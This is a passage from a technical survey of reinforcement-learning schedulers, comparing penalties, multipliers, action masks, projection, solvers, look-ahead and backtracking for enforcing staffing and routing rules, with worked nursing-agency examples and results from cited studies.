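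Chen, Mohorčič and colleagues (2026) distinguish two problems with penalties in *Should Service Requirements Be Scalarized or Constrained When Minimizing Costs?* They study programs that heat and cool commercial buildings and must keep every room within a temperature range at low energy cost.

One problem with penalties is choosing the weight. With an exact solver, a penalty gives the same answer as a hard constraint once the weight exceeds the constraint's *shadow price*, which is how much the best achievable score worsens when the requirement is made slightly stricter. But the shadow price varies from building to building. On 48 new buildings, the weight that had scored best on 30 training scenarios scored 3.9% worse than the hard constraint, which needs no weight.

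The other problem is that training can fail to find the best policy. The reward for the learned policies gave comfort about four times the weight implied by its shadow price, so the best policy would have met the requirement, but PPO training never found that policy. The table compares this fixed penalty with two methods described below: a multiplier that adjusts the weight during training and a projection that corrects each action. Losses are per step, in thousandths, and lower is better.

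| Method | Comfort loss, 50,000 steps | Comfort loss, 3 million steps | Total loss, 50,000 steps | Total loss, 1.2 million steps | Total loss, 3 million steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed penalty | 21.9 | 21.2 | 92.3 | 48.7 | 47.1 |
| Multiplier | 21.3 | 1.6 | 93.2 | 37.8 | 28.0 |
| Projection | 0.14 | 0.13 | 61.4 | 40.0 | 57.2 |

Chen and colleagues suspect that the reward was too coarse. All rooms share one reward per step, which hides each room's contribution. A scheduler that gets one score for a whole ward would have the same problem. These figures come from only two or three training runs per method, but the gap in comfort is more than a hundredfold.

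A penalty can be the better choice for a soft rule. When Chen and colleagues rescored the solver's runs, valuing comfort at much less than its shadow price, the penalty beat the hard constraint by up to 28% because meeting the requirement exactly was no longer worthwhile.

### Limits on average

A *constrained Markov decision process* adds a limit to the model from the first section. Each step has a cost as well as a reward, and the policy must maximize expected reward subject to

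E[C] ≤ ε

where C is the total or average cost over a schedule, E[C] is its expected value and ε is the limit. The cost might be hours of overtime.

The usual way to train such a policy is to let the penalty weight adjust itself. This weight is called a *Lagrange multiplier*, λ. After each round of training, the algorithm compares the average cost with the limit and sets

λ ← max(λ + η(average cost − ε), 0)

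where η is a step size. Suppose the agency allows an average of 2 hours of overtime a week, the current policy averages 5, and η is 0.1. The weight then rises by 0.3, so an hour of overtime costs 0.3 points more in the next round. If the average later falls below 2, the weight falls as well.

The limit applies to the average, so a policy with no overtime in half the weeks and 4 hours in the other half meets a 2-hour limit even though it exceeds 2 hours in half the weeks. Even the average is guaranteed only under assumptions about how well training works. Jeong and colleagues use such assumptions to prove that the expected violation averaged over K rounds of training is at most a constant divided by √K, so halving the bound takes four times as many rounds. When they removed the mask from their trained policies, at least 96% of runs broke a budget under every learned method, including those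 trained with multipliers.

In principle, this framework can express a hard rule if ε is set to zero. When the cost counts only violations, it can't be negative, so an average of zero means that violations have probability zero. But training only approaches this limit. *Autoregressive Policy Optimization for Constrained Allocation Tasks* (Winkel, Strauß and colleagues, 2024) compared five methods of this general type on three tasks with hard limits, and all five produced violations.

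### Correcting the chosen action

Another approach lets the policy choose any action, then checks the choice and replaces it if unsafe before execution. *Action replacement* substitutes a safe action, which can be chosen at random or be a fixed fallback such as idling. *Action projection* substitutes the safe action closest to the one the policy chose.

Both methods give the same guarantee as a mask if they use the same check, since only verified actions are carried out. They can also need fewer checks, which matters when a check is slow. A mask for the agency needs ten checks per step, whereas replacement with a fixed fallback needs one, provided the fallback is always safe.

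The probabilities of the actions that go ahead are different, however. Suppose the policy gives A to V1 a probability of 0.4, each of the other four allowed actions 0.025, and the five forbidden actions 0.5 in total:

| Action | Policy's own choice | With mask | With random replacement | With idle as fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A to V1 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Idle | 0.025 | 0.05 | 0.125 | 0.525 |
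| Each of the other three allowed actions | 0.025 | 0.05 | 0.125 | 0.025 |
| Five forbidden actions together | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The mask preserves the policy's 16-to-1 preference for assigning A to V1 over the other allowed actions. Random replacement reduces that preference to 4 to 1, so the program explores more. With idle as the fallback, the program idles more than half the time.

When the check replaces an action, the developer must choose which action the policy learns from. One option is to pair the action the policy chose with the reward for the action that was carried out, and possibly add a penalty whenever the check intervenes. The other is to record the substitute as if the policy had chosen it. Krasowski and colleagues advise against the second option for algorithms such as PPO, which assume that the recorded actions come from the current policy.

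Projection also loses information, because it maps different proposals to the same action. If a team can have at most 20 hours, proposals of 21 and 40 hours both become 20 and earn the same reward, so the policy does not learn that 40 was much further off. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, call this *action aliasing* and compare two ways of building the projection into training.

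If the projection is part of the simulator, the learning algorithm is unchanged, but a second network that estimates future rewards has to learn the projection's effect. If the projection is the last layer of the policy, the algorithm computes gradients through it. Raising the proposed hours from 21 to 22 leaves the projected result at 20, so the gradient in that direction is zero and the policy gets no correction. Markgraf and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, both designs have the same best achievable results. In their experiments, aliasing did more harm when the projection was part of the policy. Adding a penalty based on the distance between the proposed and projected actions helped, and the policy version could then match or beat the simulator version.

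Aliasing may also explain the projection results in the building study. The projected policy met the comfort requirement from the start, but its energy and carbon costs rose after about 1.3 million steps. Chen and colleagues did not find the cause, but they suggest the algorithm may have credited the policy's own action when the building had received a different one.

A more basic problem is that projection needs a distance between actions, and most scheduling decisions have no obvious one. If the original action assigns A to V3, for example, it is unclear why assigning B to V3 would be closer than assigning C to V2.

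### A solver after the scores

Krasowski and colleagues describe an early safety filter in which the network ranks several actions and the filter carries out the highest-ranked one that passes its check. A solver can extend this idea to a whole batch of actions. The network scores every pairing of nurse and visit, and an integer program chooses the set of pairings with the highest total score that satisfies all the rules. The reserve-driver method of Song, Shalaby and Bodur has a similar structure but uses estimates of future value instead of a network's scores.

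Suppose the agency's network gives these scores to the four allowed pairings:

| Pairing | Score |
|---|---|
| A to V1 | 2 |
| B to V1 | 5 |
| B to V3 | 1 |
| C to V2 | 3 |

A masked program that always takes the highest score sends B to V1 and then C to V2. Its total score is 8, but nobody visits V3. A solver that must fill all three visits sends A to V1, B to V3 and C to V2, for a total of 6.

The solver checks the complete batch, so it doesn't need step checks that are sufficient or an allowed action at every step. It still needs a complete rule, accurate records and a schedule that is carried out as checked, and it can't account for visits that patients haven't yet requested. If no lawful schedule exists, the employer needs a fallback. Chen and colleagues used one that first minimizes the violation and then reduces cost. For a legal limit on working hours, the only acceptable fallback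 may be to leave a visit unfilled and call a manager.

A solver also affects learning. In the agency, only one schedule is lawful, so the solver returns it whatever the scores are. The network therefore cannot learn from the rewards which scores were better.

### Dividing hours between teams

Some decisions have infinitely many possible actions. For example, a manager who divides 100 nursing hours between three teams can choose any amounts that add up to 100. The program cannot set an infinite number of logits to minus infinity, so it needs a different way to restrict the choice.

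One way is to decide one share at a time. Winkel and colleagues compute the smallest and largest share the first team could get without making the remaining limits impossible to meet. Each calculation is a linear program, an optimization problem in which all limits apply to weighted sums. The policy draws a share from that range, and the method then computes a new range for the next team.

Suppose team 2 can have at most 70% of the hours and team 3 at most 60%. The steps are then:

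1. Team 1 can have anything from 0 to 100%. The policy draws 30%, which leaves 70%.
2. Team 3 can take at most 60%, so team 2 needs at least 10%. It can have up to 70%. The policy draws 50%.
3. Team 3 gets the remaining 20%.

The result is 30, 50 and 20 hours. Winkel and colleagues prove that this procedure always satisfies the limits and can produce every lawful division. It works because the lawful divisions form a *convex* set, meaning that any mixture of two lawful divisions is also lawful. Any share between the smallest and largest possible values therefore leaves a lawful way to divide the remaining hours. This can fail if the manager has to assign whole shifts.

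The order of the teams introduces a bias. If an untrained policy draws each share uniformly from its interval and there are no other limits, the first team gets half the hours on average, the second a quarter, and so on. Winkel and colleagues correct this by adjusting the network's starting values. Their method earned more reward than the alternatives in investment, computing and artificial test problems, with no violations above a tolerance of 0.001, which would be six minutes in 100 hours. The method solves several linear programs for every decision, which is slow when there are many teams. Winkel and colleagues leave to future work limits that change with the state, as limits on weekly hours do.

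Other methods transform a proposal to fit the allowed range. Krasowski and colleagues stretch or shrink the full range onto the allowed one. If a team could in principle have 0 to 40 hours but today can have only 10 to 30, a proposal of 8 becomes

10 + 8 × (30 − 10) / (40 − 0) = 14

Their version requires both ranges to have the same midpoint. With several teams, it sets a separate range for each, so it cannot fully represent a limit on two teams' combined hours.

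Stolz, Krasowski and colleagues (2024), in *Excluding the Irrelevant*, extend masking to convex sets with three methods:

- The ray mask moves a proposal toward the center of the allowed set. If a team can have 10 to 20 hours, the center is 15. A proposal of 30 lies three fifths of the way from the center to the upper end of the full range, 40, so it becomes 18, three fifths of the way from 15 to 20. A proposal of 40 becomes 20. Projection would turn both into 20, whereas the ray mask keeps them apart and so avoids aliasing.
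- The generator mask works for shapes that a program can make by flattening, stretching and shifting a cube. The policy picks a point in the cube, and the program maps it into the allowed set.
- The distributional mask sets the probability of everything outside the allowed set to zero, as an ordinary mask does. Drawing from what is left requires a random walk inside the set.

The program must compute the center and edges of the allowed set. The ray mask does not change the usual policy gradient, because the correction for the change of shape does not depend on the network's weights. The distributional mask needs an extra term that is too hard to compute in practice, so Stolz and colleagues leave it out, and the update is only approximate. On four simulated control tasks, including two with drones, PPO learned faster and reached a higher final reward with each of the three masks than without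 one.

### Experiments with corrections and combinations

Krasowski and colleagues compared replacement, projection and masking on two simulated tasks, balancing a pendulum and stabilizing a drone that moves in a vertical plane. They tested five learning algorithms, with ten random seeds for each. All three methods prevented every safety violation. Without them, the same algorithms broke the safety limits during training, even after their performance had leveled off.

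On the drone task, random replacement earned the most reward on average and intervened less often than projection. Adding a penalty for each intervention improved both methods, and they then outperformed the unprotected algorithms. Rounding errors sometimes left projection's optimization problem without a solution.

This result gives little evidence about which method suits workforce scheduling. Three of the five algorithms had continuous actions, and their mask was the simple rescaling with matching midpoints, which gave mixed results on the drone. Krasowski and colleagues report that masking is easy to build and performs well when actions form a list, as they do when a program assigns nurses to visits. Replacement is still worth testing for these assignments, especially if the agency has a safe fallback.

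An employer can also use different methods for different rules. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Material Handling* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) schedules driverless vehicles that carry goods around a simulated factory. New tasks arrive without warning, and vehicles break down. At each decision, the policy picks a vehicle and one of four simple rules for choosing its next task, such as the earliest deadline. A mask removes busy or broken vehicles, because the rule against assigning them applies at every moment. A multiplier handles the limit on average lateness, which is 50 time units per task. The policy is rewarded for finishing all the work quickly.

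The mask ensured that every assignment went to an available vehicle, and each decision took about 2 milliseconds. An earlier method without a mask tried again whenever its choice was unavailable. It never finished because it always picked the action with the highest estimated value, which was the same unavailable one each time.

The multiplier was less dependable. Hu and colleagues ran the trained policy 30 times on each of eight training problems and eight new ones. It met the lateness limit in 75% of the trials on training problems and 74% of those on new ones. Lateness on the training problems averaged about 35, well below the limit of 50, even though a quarter of those trials exceeded it. A rule that always chose the task with the earliest deadline met the limit in 86% of the trials on training problems and 73% of those on new ones, but the work took longer to finish.

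The choice between a mask and a multiplier should depend on whether the rule is hard, not only on whether it limits something that accumulates over time. Average lateness suits a multiplier if an occasional bad day is acceptable. Weekly hours also accumulate, but a mask can enforce a legal limit on them with a running total, as the proof above shows. A multiplier can still help the policy spread those hours over the week.

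The table compares the methods for a single hard rule. Its entries of "no violations" hold only if the rule is complete, the records are accurate, and the schedule is carried out as checked.

| Method | What it promises | What it needs | Effect on learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward penalty | Nothing certain | A weight for each rule | The policy may never learn the rule |
| Constrained Markov decision process with a multiplier | A limit on average, if training succeeds | A limit and a step size | The weight adjusts itself, but the policy breaks the rule while it learns |
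| Action mask | No violations, if step checks suffice and an allowed action is always left | A check of every action at every step | The policy tries only allowed actions and keeps its preferences among them |
| Replacement | The same as a mask | A check of the chosen action and one safe substitute | The action that goes ahead may not be the one the policy chose |
| Projection | The same as a mask | A distance between actions and an optimization when the choice is unsafe | Different proposals can have the same result |
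| Solver after scoring | No violations in the batch, or proof that no lawful schedule exists | Every rule as a constraint, and time to solve | Different scores can produce the same schedule |

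## Dead ends, idle choices and duties to provide cover

A masked scheduler can pass every check and still leave a patient whom no nurse may visit. In the three-nurse agency, this happens when the program sends B to V1, which leaves nobody for V3. A *dead end* is a partial schedule like this one, which breaks no rule yet but which the program can't complete without breaking one.

Suppose the policy chooses among the allowed pairings with equal probability and never idles. The first choice then decides most of what follows:

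| First choice | Probability | What follows | Chance that V3 goes unfilled |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to V1 | 1/4 | Only B to V3 and C to V2 remain | 0 |
| B to V1 | 1/4 | B has one hour left, and V3 needs two | 1 |
| B to V3 | 1/4 | Only A to V1 and C to V2 remain | 0 |
| C to V2 | 1/4 | The policy picks A to V1, B to V1 or B to V3 | 1/3 |

The overall chance is 1/4 + 1/4 × 1/3, or one schedule in three. Training should lower that chance, because an unfilled visit earns no reward. But a guarantee has to hold whatever the policy has learned, and this one fails if the agency must visit every patient.

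### Looking one step ahead

A *look-ahead mask* tests each allowed action before the policy can choose it. The program makes the assignment in a copy of the records, then checks whether each visit still open has at least one nurse who could lawfully take it next. If any visit does not, the program removes the action from the list.

In the copy, assigning B to V1 leaves B with one hour and V3 with no possible nurse, so the check removes that action. The other three pairings remain allowed. If the policy first assigns C to V2, the same check removes B to V1 at the second step. With this check, any schedule built by a policy that never idles fills all three visits.

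The check never removes a useful action here, because nurses' remaining hours only decrease as the program assigns visits. If nobody can take V3 right after B takes V1, nobody can take it later either. If another nurse came on duty at noon, the check would have to count that nurse too.

One step of look-ahead can miss a dead end. Suppose the agency gains a nurse D, who has both skills, two hours left and a short trip to every patient, and a visit V4 that, like V3, needs both skills and two hours. If B takes V1, D could still take either V3 or V4. Each visit has a possible nurse, so the action passes, but D has time for only one of them. A second step of look-ahead would assign D to each visit in turn and find that nobody can take the other.

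The idea is older than learned scheduling and comes from constraint satisfaction, where a program assigns values to variables one at a time under a set of rules. *LABS* (2026), a statistics paper that compares its own method with this work, describes the simplest version, called forward checking. After each choice, the program removes any values of later variables that conflict with it. Stronger versions trace the consequences of each choice further and can find dead ends sooner. The program can also *backtrack*, undoing earlier choices after it reaches a dead end.

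Li, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *LMask*, define the mask that all these methods approximate. For a partial schedule p, the exact set of safe actions is

S(p) = {a : after p and a, some way of finishing breaks no rule}

An ordinary mask allows every choice in S(p) and some others. At the start of the agency's day, it allows four pairings, while S(p) contains three. Each step of look-ahead can remove some of these extra choices. Like the verified actions of Krasowski and colleagues, S(p) rules out dead ends if a lawful schedule exists at the start.

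### Why an exact mask can be hard to compute

The difficulty is easiest to see with one vehicle and time windows. The vehicle leaves a depot, visits every customer once and must reach each one before that customer's window closes. If it arrives early, it waits. Bi, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Handle Complex Constraints for Vehicle Routing Problems*, give a case with four stops:

| Stop | Window opens | Window closes |
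|---|---|---|
| 0 (depot) | 0 | 7 |
| 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 2 | 6 |

The order 0, 1, 2, 3 meets every window. After stop 1, the vehicle can reach either stop 2 or stop 3 in time, so an ordinary mask allows both. If the policy picks stop 3, the vehicle can no longer reach stop 2 before it closes.

One step of look-ahead would catch this. But an exact mask must determine, for each candidate, whether any order of all the remaining stops meets every window. Ten remaining stops have 3,628,800 possible orders, and twenty have about 2.4 quintillion. Good algorithms skip most of them, but probably none is fast in every case. With an exact mask, a program could build a lawful route by taking any allowed stop at each step, so a fast exact mask would make finding a lawful route fast too. That problem is NP-hard. No known algorithm always solves it in time that grows polynomially with the number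 of stops, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

Having several vehicles makes dead ends less likely. As Bi and colleagues point out, if one route misses a customer, another vehicle can leave the depot at the start of the day and cover that stop. A home-care agency can likewise send another nurse, but only while one with the right skills is free. *Integrating Travel Demand and Network Modelling* (2019) notes that even finding a feasible plan for vehicles with time windows is NP-complete, although exact methods can solve problems of realistic size when the constraints are tight enough. Even without travel, fitting visits of different lengths into several nurses' remaining hours is a form of bin packing, which is also NP-hard.

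Some rules do have a fast exact check. If each nurse can take only one more visit, standard matching algorithms can quickly check whether every visit can go to a different nurse, even for large agencies. The shipping problem that Bi and colleagues used as a second test is another example. A freighter picks up cargo at every port, and each port limits the load that the ship may carry there. Always sailing next to the port with the lowest limit never broke a limit in their tests, though the routes were two to three times as long as good ones.

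That rule also gives an exact mask. To check a candidate port, the program adds its cargo, sorts the remaining ports by their limits and adds up the load. If this order breaks a limit, every other order does too. Bi and colleagues looked only one step ahead instead, and their better version still found no lawful route for 7.9% of the hard problems with 100 ports. Sorting at each step would have prevented those failures. The same check works for a nurse on a single ward who can start any task now but must finish each by a deadline. Time windows are harder because some stops open late and travel times depend on the order.

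Factories also have dead ends, which engineers call deadlocks. *Dynamic Scheduling for Flexible Manufacturing Systems Based on Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which one type of job can move from machine 3 to machine 4 and another can move from machine 4 to machine 3. Each machine holds one job, so if the two jobs need to swap places, neither can move. The paper cites earlier work that prevented deadlocks with a polynomial-time rule and used one step of look-ahead to repair faulty schedules.

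When an exact check is too slow, a designer can use a quick test that catches only the obvious cases. The scheduler in *Deep Learning--Accelerated Multi-Start Large Neighborhood Search for Real-time Freight Bundling* (2025) chooses loads for a truck that must finish within a time limit. Its mask removes a pickup if the trip to that pickup, on to its delivery and then to the final depot would alone take too long. This test takes the same short time however many stops the truck has. But it ignores the truck's outstanding deliveries, so some impossible pickups get through, and the reward includes a penalty to discourage them.

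### What look-ahead achieved in 2024

Bi and colleagues built their method, Proactive Infeasibility Prevention (PIP), on POMO, a standard neural network for routing. They added a fixed-weight penalty for total lateness and the number of late stops, and a mask that looks one step ahead. Because that mask is slow to compute during training, a second version learned to predict it.

Their hardest test used 10,000 problems with 100 stops each, on a square map 100 units wide. For each problem, they put the stops in a random order and set each stop's time window around the time when a vehicle following that order would arrive. The windows were 50 units wide on average. Every problem therefore has a lawful route, so any failure to find one comes from the method. The policy built eight routes per problem from rotated and mirrored copies of the map.

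| Training | Steps of look-ahead when building routes | Routes that broke a window | Problems with no lawful route among the eight | Time for all 10,000 problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty only | 0 | 100% | 100% | 21 seconds |
| Penalty and computed look-ahead | 0 | 100% | 100% | 21 seconds |
| Penalty and computed look-ahead | 1 | 31.5% | 16.3% | 48 seconds |
| Penalty and computed look-ahead | 2 | 26.9% | 12.9% | 35 minutes |
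| Penalty and learned mask | 0 | 79.7% | 63.3% | 21 seconds |
| Penalty and learned mask | 1 | 13.2% | 6.5% | 48 seconds |
| Penalty and learned mask | 2 | 11.6% | 5.6% | 35 minutes |

Adding one step of look-ahead raised the share of lawful routes from zero to more than half. A second step took more than 40 times as long and helped only a little. Bi and colleagues found that most failures began in the first few stops of a route, so a designer might save time by looking ahead only at those stops.

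The learned mask also made training 5.8 times as fast at this size, but on hard problems with 50 stops it left 3.1% unsolved, compared with 2.7% for the computed mask. The classifier was also delicate to train because one kind of label could outnumber the other by 20 to 1. Without a correction for this imbalance, it could get every example of the rarer kind wrong, which left the policy with no lawful routes.

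More attempts would not have fixed most of the remaining failures. All eight attempts failed in 6.5% of problems. If the 13.2% of routes that were faulty had been spread at random, this would have happened in about one problem in 11 million, so the failures were concentrated in particular cases. Tripling the attempts to 24 only reduced the share of failed problems to 5.2%. A scheduler that fails on a certain kind of day is therefore likely to fail again if the employer reruns it.

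Bi and colleagues also compared their policy with LKH-3, a leading heuristic solver for routing problems. LKH-3 improves a route over many trials, so its results depend on how long it runs. These are the results for the same hard problems:

| Method | Time per problem | Problems with no lawful route |
|---|---|---|
| Learned policy, one step of look-ahead | 0.9 seconds | 6.48% |
| LKH-3, stopped early | 0.9 seconds | 97.28% |
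| LKH-3, 100 trials | 5.1 seconds | 53.11% |
| LKH-3, 1,000 trials | 23 seconds | 2.57% |
| LKH-3, 10,000 trials | 3.2 minutes | 0.07% |
| Learned policy, then 100 trials of LKH-3 | 5.1 seconds | 0.21% |

The learned policy was far better when each problem had less than a second. On the easy and medium problems, though, LKH-3 solved every 100-stop case in the same 0.9 seconds and found shorter routes. For an agency that plans tomorrow's rounds overnight and has three minutes for each route, LKH-3 is the safer choice even on the hard problems. The combination in the last row suits a dispatcher who has to answer within seconds.

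### Undoing a choice

Unlike the 2024 policy, LMask, by Li and colleagues, can take back a decision. It starts each step with a set of possible next stops, which it gets from an ordinary mask or one with look-ahead. If the set is empty, it goes back one stop, rules out the choice that led to the dead end and picks again.

Suppose the agency's program has no look-ahead and assigns B to V1, then C to V2. Nobody can then take V3, so the program undoes the assignment of C to V2 and rules it out. No other pairing is possible after B to V1, so the program undoes that as well. It is back at the start with three choices left, all of which lead to a full schedule.

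Li and colleagues prove that if a lawful route exists and the program may backtrack without limit, every route it produces is lawful. It also has some chance of producing any lawful route, because it strikes out a choice only when no lawful way to continue remains. Like the earlier proofs, this guarantee doesn't depend on what the network has learned. But in the worst case the program could try an enormous number of partial routes before it succeeds.

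In practice, therefore, the program limits how much it backtracks. If it hits a dead end after reaching that limit, it reopens every unvisited stop, even those the vehicle can't get to in time, so that it can complete the route. This fallback is wrong for a hard rule, because a home-care version would send V3 a nurse without the skills or the hours. An employer should change this step so that the program leaves the visit open and reports it.

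With the budget that Li and colleagues used, the fallback did no damage on the hardest time-window problems. They generated their own test problems with 100 stops and ran the 2024 methods on them too:

| Method | Routes that broke a window | Problems with no lawful route | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIP, computed look-ahead | 31.74% | 16.68% | 28 seconds |
| PIP, learned mask in training | 13.59% | 6.60% | 31 seconds |
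| LMask | 0.00% | 0.00% | 18 seconds |

LMask left 0.26% of the hard cases unsolved on the shipping problem with 100 ports, so the zeros in the table apply to only one kind of problem.

Backtracking was a faster way to avoid dead ends than deeper look-ahead. Raising the backtracking limit by 100 steps added about two seconds to the run, while one more level of look-ahead made PIP roughly ten times slower and barely reduced its failures. But the learned policy still had to make good initial choices, so that few needed undoing. Two simple heuristics that could also backtrack solved none of the hard problems with 100 stops. Li and colleagues also gave the network a count of how often the program had already backtracked from its current position, because the network could not otherwise distinguish a fresh partial route from a corrected one.

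### Repairing finished routes

*Towards Efficient Constraint Handling in Neural Solvers for Routing Problems* (Bi, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes a different approach, called Construct-and-Refine. One network builds complete routes, some of which arrive late at certain stops. A second network then repairs them in 5 to 20 steps, each of which cuts up to four links between stops and joins the pieces in a new order.

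The two networks train together. When a repair improves a route, the first network learns to imitate the improved version. Training also rewards the first network for producing varied routes, which gives the second a wider range to repair. Adding the repair network helped little unless the two trained together. On hard problems with 50 stops, PIP alone left 2.67% unsolved. Adding a repair network to a PIP policy that had already finished training reduced this only to 2.59%, while training both together reduced it to 0.00% after rounding.

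That last result took 52 seconds for 10,000 problems, while LKH-3 took seven hours and left 0.12% unsolved. With 100 stops, Construct-and-Refine left 0.02% unsolved in 2.4 minutes. Unlike unlimited backtracking, a fixed number of repair steps doesn't guarantee that the final route obeys the rules, so a program still has to check each route before anyone uses it.

The results for 100 stops cannot be set beside those from 2024. Bi and colleagues made the windows wider as the number of stops grew, so that with 100 stops they were 100 units wide on average instead of 50. Older methods show how much easier the new problems are:

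| Method | Unsolved, 2024 windows | Unsolved, 2026 windows |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty only | 100% | 38.2% |
| PIP, one step of look-ahead | 16.3% | 7.0% |

Some of the improvement may come from retraining, but the wider windows are the obvious difference. After training on loose windows, Bi and colleagues' system left 3.52% of problems unsolved on the original tight ones. For problems with 50 stops, the window widths are the same in both years, so the comparison is fair.

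*Beware of the Classical Benchmark Instances for the Traveling Salesman Problem* (2025) makes a similar point about older test sets, where the distribution of time windows appears to matter more than the number of customers. It also quotes earlier work in which an exact algorithm's running time grew exponentially with the width of the windows. Tight windows can therefore help an exact method by ruling out most visiting orders, but they make dead ends more common for a learned policy. A buyer who sees a low failure rate should ask how tight the windows were and whether the agency's are tighter.

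### What an idle action secures

In these routing problems the vehicle has to visit every stop, but a staff scheduling program with an idle action always has an allowed choice. In the dead end after B takes V1 and C takes V2, it can idle and finish the day without breaking any rule about skills, travel or hours, but the patient waiting for V3 gets no visit.

An idle action can also make gaps more common. Suppose the program has three steps, idling uses up a step, and the policy chooses uniformly at random from the allowed actions, including idle. It then fills all three visits in about 18% of schedules (11/60), compared with 67% when it could not idle.

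An idle action is harmless when the work can wait indefinitely. In routing problems where the vehicle's capacity is the only rule, the vehicle can return to the depot, unload and set out again until every customer has a delivery. Li and colleagues use this case to show when an ordinary mask is exact. Nurses cannot always make up postponed work this way because the hours in a week are limited.

Masking the idle action whenever the program could make an assignment does not guarantee cover. It gives the policy from the start of this section, which left V3 unfilled in one schedule of three. A mask can compel an action only by removing all the others, so the right action must still be possible when it is needed. To enforce the duty to fill every visit, the mask must keep the program out of dead ends from the first step, which brings back the extra computation of look-ahead.

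### A scheduler in orbit

The learned scheduler for NASA's Carruthers Geocorona Observatory is an example of how a working system divides the two kinds of rule. The spacecraft studies the outermost layer of Earth's atmosphere, and the scheduler has been the mission's default since launch in September 2025. Zhang, Craig and Waldrop (2026) describe the scheduler in *Deep RL for Fast Long-Horizon Operations Scheduling on NASA's Carruthers Geocorona Observatory*.

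The policy chooses from a library of activity blocks, which are fixed sequences of images that already satisfy the camera's own rules, such as the pause needed to turn a filter wheel. A two-month schedule takes about 900 of these decisions. At each decision, a mask removes every block that would exceed a power or heat limit or overlap a period reserved for maneuvers and communications. Typically, about 90% of the blocks are unavailable.

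The spacecraft must also photograph Earth in a set sequence every day, complete certain calibrations once, and repeat another calibration after every 21 to 24 hours of Earth imaging. The mask does not enforce these duties. The policy gets a reward for completing the daily sequence and the one-time calibrations, and a heavy penalty for missing them or breaking the 21-to-24-hour rule.

Zhang and colleagues added a do-nothing action, which advances the clock by 30 seconds, so that some action is always available. In an early version, where the scientific part of the reward consisted only of penalties, the policy learned to choose this action repeatedly because it delayed the next penalty. They fixed this by rewarding improvements in measurement quality and adding a small penalty for each idle step. A staff-scheduling policy penalized for travel and overtime could learn to stall in the same way.

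Waiting can also count toward the limits that a mask enforces. After taking an image, the spacecraft keeps pointing at its last target, and the mission's formulas count that idle time toward some of the power limits. A mask therefore has to account for both the image and the wait that may follow it. Similarly, a nurse's wait between visits may count toward limits on paid hours or shift length.

After tuning, 99% of the schedules met every requirement. The rest missed some mandatory imaging, but none broke a power or heat limit. This is the pattern to expect when a mask enforces prohibitions and a reward encourages duties. A version trained without the mask never found a feasible schedule in the same amount of training.

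To deal with the remaining 1%, the mission draws 50 schedules from the trained policy, discards any that are incomplete, and keeps the one with the best expected measurements. Two teams check it independently before upload. A hospital could copy the method, although redrawing helps only if a full schedule exists and the policy has a reasonable chance of finding it. A hospital may also be less able to tolerate failures, because a missed insulin injection can hospitalize a patient, whereas a missed calibration loses the mission some scientific data.

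### Cover as a soft rule

Rostering models often accept from the start that cover may fall short. For each day, unit and shift, the nurse-rostering model of Hu and colleagues requires

nurses assigned + v ≥ nurses required

where v is the number of missing nurses, and the objective charges a penalty for each one. If a night shift needs three nurses and gets two, v is 1. Because v can be as large as necessary, the cover requirement can never make the problem unsolvable. It does the same job as an idle action, but it also records how many nurses are missing and where.

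The choice is sensible when there may not be enough staff. It also means that a "feasible" roster can leave a ward without a nurse, so zero hard-rule violations in such a model is not evidence of adequate cover.

### Bad choices and real shortages

An unfilled visit can mean that the program made a bad choice or that the agency has too few staff. If B is at work and the program sends B to V1, the program caused the gap, because a full schedule existed that morning. If B is off sick, nobody could have filled V3. The final schedule looks much the same in both cases, with V3 open and no rule broken. A manager who confuses the two cases might hire a nurse when the agency needs better software, or make the opposite mistake.

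A solver can help determine whether a shortage was avoidable. Starting from the records at the beginning of the day, it searches for a lawful schedule that fills every visit. If it finds one, the shortage was avoidable. If an exact solver proves that none exists, the agency is short of staff, skills or hours for that set of visits. When a learned policy or a heuristic such as LKH-3 fails to find a schedule, that does not prove that none exists.

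The distinction also affects how a look-ahead mask should work. With B off sick, no nurse can cover V3. A mask that rejects any action leaving a visit without a nurse would therefore reject everything, including assigning A to V1 and C to V2, and two patients would lose visits that the agency could have made. The program should instead calculate the most visits it can fill and reject only actions that lower that number. Without B the maximum is two, and both assignments preserve it. If B is at work, the maximum is three, and assigning B to V1 lowers it to two.

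Counting visits treats them as equally important, which they may not be. If the agency can fill only two of three visits, someone has to decide which patient waits, and that decision should not depend on which action the network scores highest.

Changes during the day make the diagnosis harder. Suppose B takes a routine visit at nine, and at noon a new patient who needs both skills calls. A solver whose data includes the call can find a schedule that keeps B free, but the program did not have that data at nine. To judge the program fairly, the agency has to save the records as they stood at each decision and run the solver on those. It can then count separately the visits lost through the program's bad choices, those that nobody could have filled that morning, and those that became impossible later because of a call or an absence.

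## Many rules at once

A real agency has many rules, and each one removes choices. The usual way to combine them is to compute one mask per rule and allow an action only if every mask allows it. At the start of the day in the three-nurse agency, the skills mask forbids four of the nine pairings and the travel mask forbids sending B to V2, which leaves four pairings and the idle action.

Stappert and colleagues also define an alternative that ranks the masks. The program uses the higher-ranked mask if that mask forbids at least one action, and otherwise uses the other. This doesn't work when both rules are hard. If skills rank above travel, the program always uses the skills mask at the start of the day, so it ignores the travel limit and can send B to V2.

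Several masks applied together can rule out every action, even when each one alone allows some. For example, after nurse B takes V1, the skills mask still allows B to take V3 and the hours mask allows A or C, but no nurse passes both.

### How quickly choices run out

If each rule allows 80% of all pairings and the rules are independent, ten rules together allow 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, of them. The table also shows how often a visit would have no allowed nurse.

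| Number of rules | Pairings left | Visits with no allowed nurse, staff of 10 | Visits with no allowed nurse, staff of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 33% | 2% | under 0.1% |
| 10 | 11% | 32% | 3% |
| 15 | 4% | 70% | 34% |

Real rules overlap, and the number of pairings still allowed depends on how much. Suppose ten rules each forbid 20% of pairings. If all ten forbid the same pairings, 80% remain, but if each forbids different ones, five rules are enough to forbid everything. An agency can find out how many pairings its own rules leave by counting the allowed ones on past days.

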